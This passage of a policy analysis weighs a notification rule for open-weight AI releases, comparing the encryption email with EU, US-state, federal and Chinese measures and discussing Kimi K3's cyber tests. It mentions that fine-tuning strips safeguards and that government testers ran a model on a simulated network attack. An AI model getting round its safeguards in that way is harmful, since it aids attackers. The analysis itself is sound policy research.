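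European legislators drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact about open weights. Recital 112 implies that if developers and officials can do little after release, they should talk beforehand. The American exclusion makes more sense if its purpose was to help American open models compete, since even a voluntary review can delay a release. MacCarthy thinks the exclusion is shortsighted even for that purpose. He would require every model, foreign or domestic, to follow American safety procedures before entering the US market, which would give China a reason to cooperate on reducing the risks.

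### China's draft export controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne reported, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that some of them involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would require a license to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It is narrower on that point than the letter that led Anthropic to turn off two of its models in June.

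Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would qualify for simplified licensing. The simplified license suggests that the exemption does not cover the act of publishing. If so, a Chinese lab could freely share weights that were already online, but might need a license to post a restricted model for the first time. The American rule on published material avoids this result because it also covers the act of publishing.

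The draft has not yet taken final effect, but companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. It is unclear how this applies to an open release, which has no foreign buyer to name. A simplified license could be nearly as quick as a notice, but officials could still refuse it.

### The closest match to the encryption email

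California's transparency report, which New York copied, is the existing duty most like the encryption email. It too is due by the time of release, requires only basic facts from smaller developers and needs no approval. The main difference is that developers publish the report instead of emailing it to the government. That may not matter much, because so few developers train models above 10^26 operations that an official could check all their websites. California could make the report more like the encryption email by requiring developers to email its web address to the Office of Emergency Services.

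Article 52 is also arguably the closest match to the encryption email, since it is the only measure in force under which officials receive a notice about a particular model, open or closed. But the notice is triggered by training rather than release, is usually due months earlier, and comes with much heavier duties. The similarity is mainly in who receives the notice.

The thresholds leave large gaps. A San Francisco company that publishes weights trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has to notify the European Commission but does not have to publish a report at release under California or New York law. At 2 × 10^26 operations, it must also publish the California report and, from January, the New York one. None of these measures requires it to tell the US federal government that it is publishing the weights.

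| Measure | Trigger | What the developer provides | To whom | When | Are open weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training above 10^25 operations | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | Yes |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act, transparency report | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | The public | Before or at release | Yes |
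| New York RAISE Act, registration | A large developer's work on a frontier model in the state | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | Department of Financial Services | Before developing, deploying or operating the model; renewed every two years | Yes |
| 2023 executive order (revoked January 2025) | Training or planned training above 10^26 operations | Plans, security measures and test results | Commerce Department | During development | Yes, but no separate notice of publication |
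| BIS proposal of 2024 (never final) | Training above 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster | An email, then answers to questions | BIS | Every quarter | Yes, but no separate notice of publication |
| US voluntary review, 2026 | Release of a "state-of-the-art" closed model | Access to the model | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | Reportedly not |
| China's draft controls, 2026 | Export of a listed technology | License application, simplified for open source | Commerce ministry | Before export | Apparently for a first release; not if already public |

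## What a notification for open-weight releases would require and achieve

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that names the encryption email as a model for open-weight AI. Writers on AI policy often mention the encryption disputes of the 1990s, but to make other points. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the government failed to restrict encryption because code is easy to copy, and that AI should therefore be governed through hardware. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions the encryption lawsuits while discussing the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

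Registries come closest to the same idea. *AI Model Registries* (2024) presents them as a basic tool for governing AI and argues that regulators need to know exactly which parts of each model the developer has made public.

The table compares the encryption notice with one possible notice for open weights. The second design is only an illustration.

| Part | Encryption notice | Possible notice for open weights |
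|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Publishing encryption source code; since 2021, only non-standard cryptography | Publishing weights trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Content | The code's internet address or a copy | Address, hashes, computation used and test results |
| Timing | By the time of posting | At release, or 30 days earlier if the model may add a dangerous ability |
| Recipient | BIS and the NSA | The government's AI testing center |
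| Updates | From 2004, only if the code moved | Only for substantially new weights |
| Modified copies | Probably a new notice | None, unless the extra training was very large |
| Penalty for silence | The posting was an unlicensed export | A fine, but the release stays legal |

### Computation as the trigger

Until 2021 the encryption rule covered almost any program that used encryption, and Debian ended up reporting every new package. A rule that covered every set of weights would have the same problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Even among the ten most popular, some were about 400 times larger than others.

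Training computation is the easiest way to pick out the largest models, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Developers usually multiply the number of parameters (the individual weights) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. They multiply by six because each token requires about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

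Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which divides most of the parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company's announcement of its largest open model, reports that each token passes through 16 of the model's 896 experts. The estimate uses only the parameters that a token passes through, called active parameters.

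A model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs about:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is just above the European threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the 10^26 that California and New York chose. If the model had a trillion parameters in total, counting all of them would give 2.4 × 10^26, above both thresholds, so a rule has to define the calculation. The example is realistic in size. Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters, about 41 billion of them active, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026).

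A developer could stay below a threshold on purpose. For example, training the same model on 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion would take 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

Fixed numbers also go out of date. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) points out in the *Recommendations* of its 2024 report on open models that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model had enough parameters to meet the definition in Biden's executive order. Moonshot estimates that its new methods use computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as those behind its previous generation. If so, 4 × 10^25 operations now achieve what once took Moonshot 10^26.

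### Capability or novelty as the trigger

Officials care more about what a model can do than about how much computation went into it. When BIS proposed its AI reporting rule in 2024, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, told the agency that evaluating capabilities was a far better starting point than relying on computation alone.

But the result depends on what the testers measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test AI models, had Kimi K3 attack a small simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A notice requirement for any model that can complete the attack would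 cover Kimi K3, but a requirement for models that can do so reliably would not.

A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities, because finding one could trigger the notification requirement.

A novelty test would be the closest equivalent of the 2021 encryption rule, which now covers only methods that officials cannot look up. Copying the encryption test literally would work badly for weights, because published weights don't show how the developer trained the model or everything it can do, whereas a cipher's source code shows how the cipher works. Meta, for example, published Llama 3's weights but not its training data or code. If undisclosed methods made a model "non-standard", most open-weight models would need a notice.

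A more useful test of novelty is whether a model can do something dangerous that no model already available for download can do. Thinking Machines used roughly this standard for Inkling and a smaller version of it. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. By the same standard, Kimi K3 would probably have needed a notice. It scored 32 percent on a test of writing software exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), while GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking a month earlier, scored 24 percent.

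The weakness of this test is that developers would judge their own models. They could call each of several small improvements immaterial, even if the improvements together made a large difference.

A rule could combine the three triggers. Developers that used enough computation to train a model would send a short notice at release, and those whose models might pose a new danger would also have to send it 30 days ahead. If developers that had not tested their models also had to wait 30 days, they would gain nothing by avoiding tests. Biological models would need separate treatment, because NTIA found that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. Biden's order had set a much lower computation threshold for biological models.

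### What the notice would contain

Publishers of encryption code could send officials a copy, but this is impractical for large models. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes.

An address is also less useful for weights than for source code. An official could follow a link to encryption code and read it, but learning much about a model requires running it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running K3. An office without that equipment would learn more from temporary access to a copy on the developer's servers.

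A hash of each file would let officials check that the weights they tested are the ones the developer released, because changing even one number in a file produces a completely different hash. For the same reason, a hash cannot identify modified copies, such as weights compressed to run on a laptop, even though the compressed model may behave almost identically.

The most valuable part of a notice would be test results, particularly from tests with the safeguards removed. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Thinking Machines therefore trained versions of its two models to comply with harmful requests and tested whether those versions could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The government could ask developers to state in the notice whether they ran such a test and what they found. Asking for such facts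 is also constitutionally safer than asking for opinions.

A notice should be required if anybody can download the weights, regardless of the license. Kimi K3's license requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. BXA treated royalty-bearing encryption code differently in 2000, but an attacker is unlikely to care about license terms.

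### Recipient, updates and penalties

If notices about AI models went to BIS, like the encryption emails, the officials receiving them would be able to restrict exports. CAISI would be a better recipient because it already tests models and does not issue licenses. The draft of the voluntary federal review gave the work to CAISI and the NSA, according to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*. CAISI would still need help from experts in other agencies, especially on biology.

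If a new notice were due only when the address changed, as under the encryption rule from 2004 onward, an AI company could report a weak model and later upload a much stronger one to the same page. A rule for weights should therefore require a new notice only when the weights are substantially new. Moving an unchanged model to another website would need no notice, since the hashes would still match.

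Most people who adapt an open model should not have to send a notification. Training the example model on another billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^20 operations, or one forty-thousandth of the original computation. The EU's cutoff for modified models is a third of the original computation, which would be 4 × 10^24 operations for this model.

This leaves a gap, because a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. But people who do that to cause harm would not report themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that improvements after release can make a model significantly more capable than the initial safety tests suggested. Officials would have to retest popular models from time to time instead of relying on the original notice.

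Failures to notify would be easier to detect for open-weight models than they were for encryption software. BIS never knew how many encryption programs went unreported, but a company that wants people to use a very large model has to tell them where to find it. A requirement to give 30 days' notice would be harder to enforce, because officials would discover a violation only after the weights were public, when a fine could no longer prevent the release. A company racing a competitor might accept a $1 million fine, the maximum under California's law, to release a month early.

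### One model under two rules

Suppose a company in Denver trains the example model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This takes about ten weeks on 2,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. The company must notify the European Commission if it offers the model in the EU, but no US law requires a notice or a report at release.

Under a rule requiring notice at release, the company emails CAISI the address, hashes, computation and test results, and posts the weights a minute later. CAISI downloads and tests them, and a week later it finds that the model, with its safeguards removed, can write a working attack on a common type of office router. CAISI warns the manufacturer, which starts preparing a fix. Criminals have also had access to the model for that week, and the manufacturer does not know whether any of them have found the same flaw.

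If the company has to give 30 days' notice, CAISI can test a hosted copy while the weights are still private. If it finds the flaw and tells the manufacturer on the seventh day, the manufacturer has 23 days to send out a fix before anyone can download the model. Some customers will not have installed the fix by then, but attackers no longer have a head start. The company can also train the model further or postpone the release, though the rule does not require either.

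The longer period raises a practical problem because the model may change after notice is given. If engineers fix an ordinary bug on the twentieth day, the weights and their hashes change. Restarting the 30 days after every change would discourage late improvements, including safety fixes, but ignoring all changes would let a company give notice of an unfinished model and publish a much better one. The rule could restart the period only after substantial further training, but it would need a threshold for what counts as substantial.

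If CAISI finds nothing, the company has lost a month for officials to confirm that the model was no more dangerous than expected. This is a reason to require advance notice only when there is some sign of a new danger.

### Kimi K3's eleven days

A developer can announce a model before releasing its weights even if no law requires it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and made it available online the same day. It promised to publish the weights by July 27 and said it was working in the meantime with open-source maintainers and companies that would run the model for customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a public countdown on Hugging Face, showed the date and the page where the weights would appear, so any government that looked at it could get much of what an advance notice would contain.

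UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on July 23, four days before the weights came out. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but that it was well behind the best closed models. The most serious outcome in the exploit test was running code of the model's choice on the target. K3 never did this in 41 attempts, whereas the strongest models did it in 20 of 41 on average. Moonshot released the weights on July 27 as promised. Willison noted that day that seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models.

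The 11 days allowed useful but incomplete testing. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until they had the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they reported no biological tests. A legally required notice could fill these gaps if it came with suitable access to the model.

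Moonshot had commercial reasons for the gap and could have made it shorter. Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights on the day it announced the model, although four outside organizations had tested it privately beforehand. A law would mainly make such gaps dependable. The K3 assessment is evidence that governments can test quickly, but it mentions no security flaw fixed during the 11 days, so it is not evidence that defenders will use the time.

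### What defenders could do with a warning

In cybersecurity, the case for advance notice is based on how researchers often report software flaws: they tell the software's maker privately and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Thinking Machines compares this practice with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to prepare their defenses. Anthropic had reported that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

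Those organizations received access to the model as well as advance warning of its release. A hospital that learns only that a powerful model will appear in 30 days does not know which of its systems to fix. The notice would help the hospital only if someone used the time to test the model and passed on specific findings.

Biological misuse is harder to prepare for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in July 2026 that sufficiently capable models may be able to turn viruses into weapons quickly, while a defense would take several years at best. No vaccine program could finish in 30 days, but officials could find out in that time whether the model gives dangerous help and tell the developer. They could also warn laboratories and companies that make DNA to order, which could examine suspicious requests more closely.

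The most effective precaution may have to come before training. Thinking Machines suggests that dangerous biological ability depends partly on specific documents in the training data, such as laboratory protocols. In early experiments, removing such material made models worse at harmful biological tasks without affecting unrelated abilities. The company calls this an open research question, because a capable model might work out what its developers removed. If the method works, it will be far easier to use before training than a month before release. The European notice is due once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, so it fits that timing better than a notice modeled on the encryption email.

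### Recall and foreign publishers

A notice would not make it possible to recall a model after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no way to withdraw all existing copies of a published model. If CAISI found a serious danger the day after a release, it could ask Hugging Face to remove the files, but it could not ask the thousands of people who might already have copies to delete them.

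An American law would also be hard to enforce against Moonshot, which is in Beijing. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Congress has so far restricted Chinese models only through the government's own purchases, for example by ordering DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems. It could similarly bar agencies from buying services built on models whose developers had sent no notice. That might persuade a company that wants government customers, but not one content with other users. Amodei concludes that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

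Being unable to bind foreign companies weakens a notice requirement less than a license requirement. Denying an American company permission to publish achieves little if a Chinese company publishes something equivalent. If a foreign company sends no notice, officials can often find the information on its website, as with Kimi K3.

But a notice might then provide information mainly about the developers who already disclose the most. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that American companies test rigorously and publish extensive documentation, and contrasts them with Chinese companies that do neither.

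### The monitoring advice of 2024

NTIA's July 2024 report is the closest thing to an official US case for collecting information about open weights, although it did not propose an email notification like the one for encryption. The report is not current policy, since the executive order behind it is no longer in force.

NTIA advised the government to gather evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks became great enough. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

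NTIA defined the "policymaking runway" as the time between when a leading closed model gains an ability and when open models catch up. If a closed model learns to find software flaws in April and an open one matches it in December, officials have had eight months to prepare. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. A register of dated release notices with comparable test results would help officials track whether the lag was shrinking.

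NTIA wanted this information because restrictions work best if imposed before an ability appears in any open model. A notice at release would come too late for that model but could help with the next one. NTIA also recommended criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, which goes further than a notice.

### Staged release

A notice marks a single date, but developers can also widen access to a model gradually. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* considered requiring gradual release and quoted Anthony Barrett's proposal that developers publish weights only after a period of controlled access had revealed no substantial harm.

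Thinking Machines made the most detailed proposal of this kind in 2026. Trusted defenders would use the model first, through the company's servers, to find weaknesses and fix them. Vetted users could then fine-tune it there to build defensive tools, while safety researchers examined its internal workings. Next, the public would get access that the company could monitor. The company would publish the weights last, and only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so.

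Unlike a notice, staged release lets the company cut off a user or withdraw the model at every stage but the last. The disadvantage is that some models might never become open, since Thinking Machines expressly does not promise that every model will reach the final stage. It also has not yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move forward or how to measure whether society is ready, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is delaying a release out of caution or for commercial reasons.

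Özcan and colleagues make a similar proposal, with a middle tier in which only credentialed researchers may download the weights. They compare this tier with medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which checks researchers before giving them data. The restriction works as long as nobody leaks a copy. A database's operator can suspend a researcher who breaks the rules, but neither the operator nor an AI developer can retrieve files that have already spread.

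Amodei's proposal is stricter for the most capable models. It would require all of them, open and closed, to undergo safety testing before release. His company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models and could benefit from rules that slowed open ones, though Amodei denies that this is the aim and opposes banning open models.

A notice could support any of these plans, since officials would learn from it that a model was about to reach the final stage, but on its own it would not determine whether the model should.

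### Paperwork that nobody reads

Critics have good evidence for their first objection, since BIS admitted that it did not review the encryption emails. The history of testing is also discouraging. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to the Just Security article, whose author was working on AI diplomacy at the State Department. CAISI found the model without a notice, and a notice would not have made anyone publish the results.

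A better rule would also give duties to CAISI, as the recipient of the notifications. CAISI could have a week to decide whether to test a model and a fixed period to publish what it found, apart from details that would help attackers. The requirement could expire after three years unless Congress saw evidence that officials had used the notifications. That evidence would also help the government defend the rule in court.

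The same article estimates that a robust testing program at CAISI would cost $60 million a year, and describes CAISI as underfunded even for its present work. If Congress will not provide the staff to test models, an advance notice would delay developers without any benefit, and only the short notice at release would be worth having.

### Drift into licensing

Open-model developers have reason to fear that a notice requirement could become a licensing requirement. Mayer Brown warns that the precedent set by the June 2026 letter to Anthropic could affect far more than one or two developers. An official who wants to stop an open release has to know about it beforehand, and a 30-day notice would provide that information. NTIA's report will not reassure critics either, because it recommended monitoring partly to preserve the option of restricting some models later.

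Congress could reduce the risk by stating that the company may publish after 30 days even if officials object, and by barring the government from using a notice as grounds for an export order. Sending the notices to CAISI instead of BIS would help a little, but both are part of the Commerce Department. A later Congress could remove these protections, and an administration might informally ask the company to wait.

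Notice at release largely avoids this problem, since officials cannot delay a release that has already happened, but it also gives up most of the benefit to defenders. The choice between notice before release and notice at release therefore depends partly on how much developers trust the government to use early information only for testing and warnings.

### The burden on small developers

NTIA warned that monitoring could be costly for smaller companies and that compulsory disclosures might expose trade secrets. A company that can run 2,000 advanced chips for ten weeks can easily afford to file a short notice, and a student who fine-tunes its model would not have to file one. Officials could keep commercially sensitive figures confidential.

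Testing costs more than filling out a form. Thinking Machines used four outside organizations as well as its own staff for its tests. A rule that made developers wait 30 days unless they had run similar tests would burden a company making its first large model more than it would burden an established laboratory. CAISI could offer to run the tests itself, but that would again require money and staff.

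A threshold that spares small developers now may eventually cover them. NTIA expected that personal computers might someday train models comparable to the most advanced ones of 2024. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers will cross 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But as training methods improve, models below the threshold will become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Somebody would have to review the number every year or two. BIS avoided this task with encryption by asking whether a method was already public.
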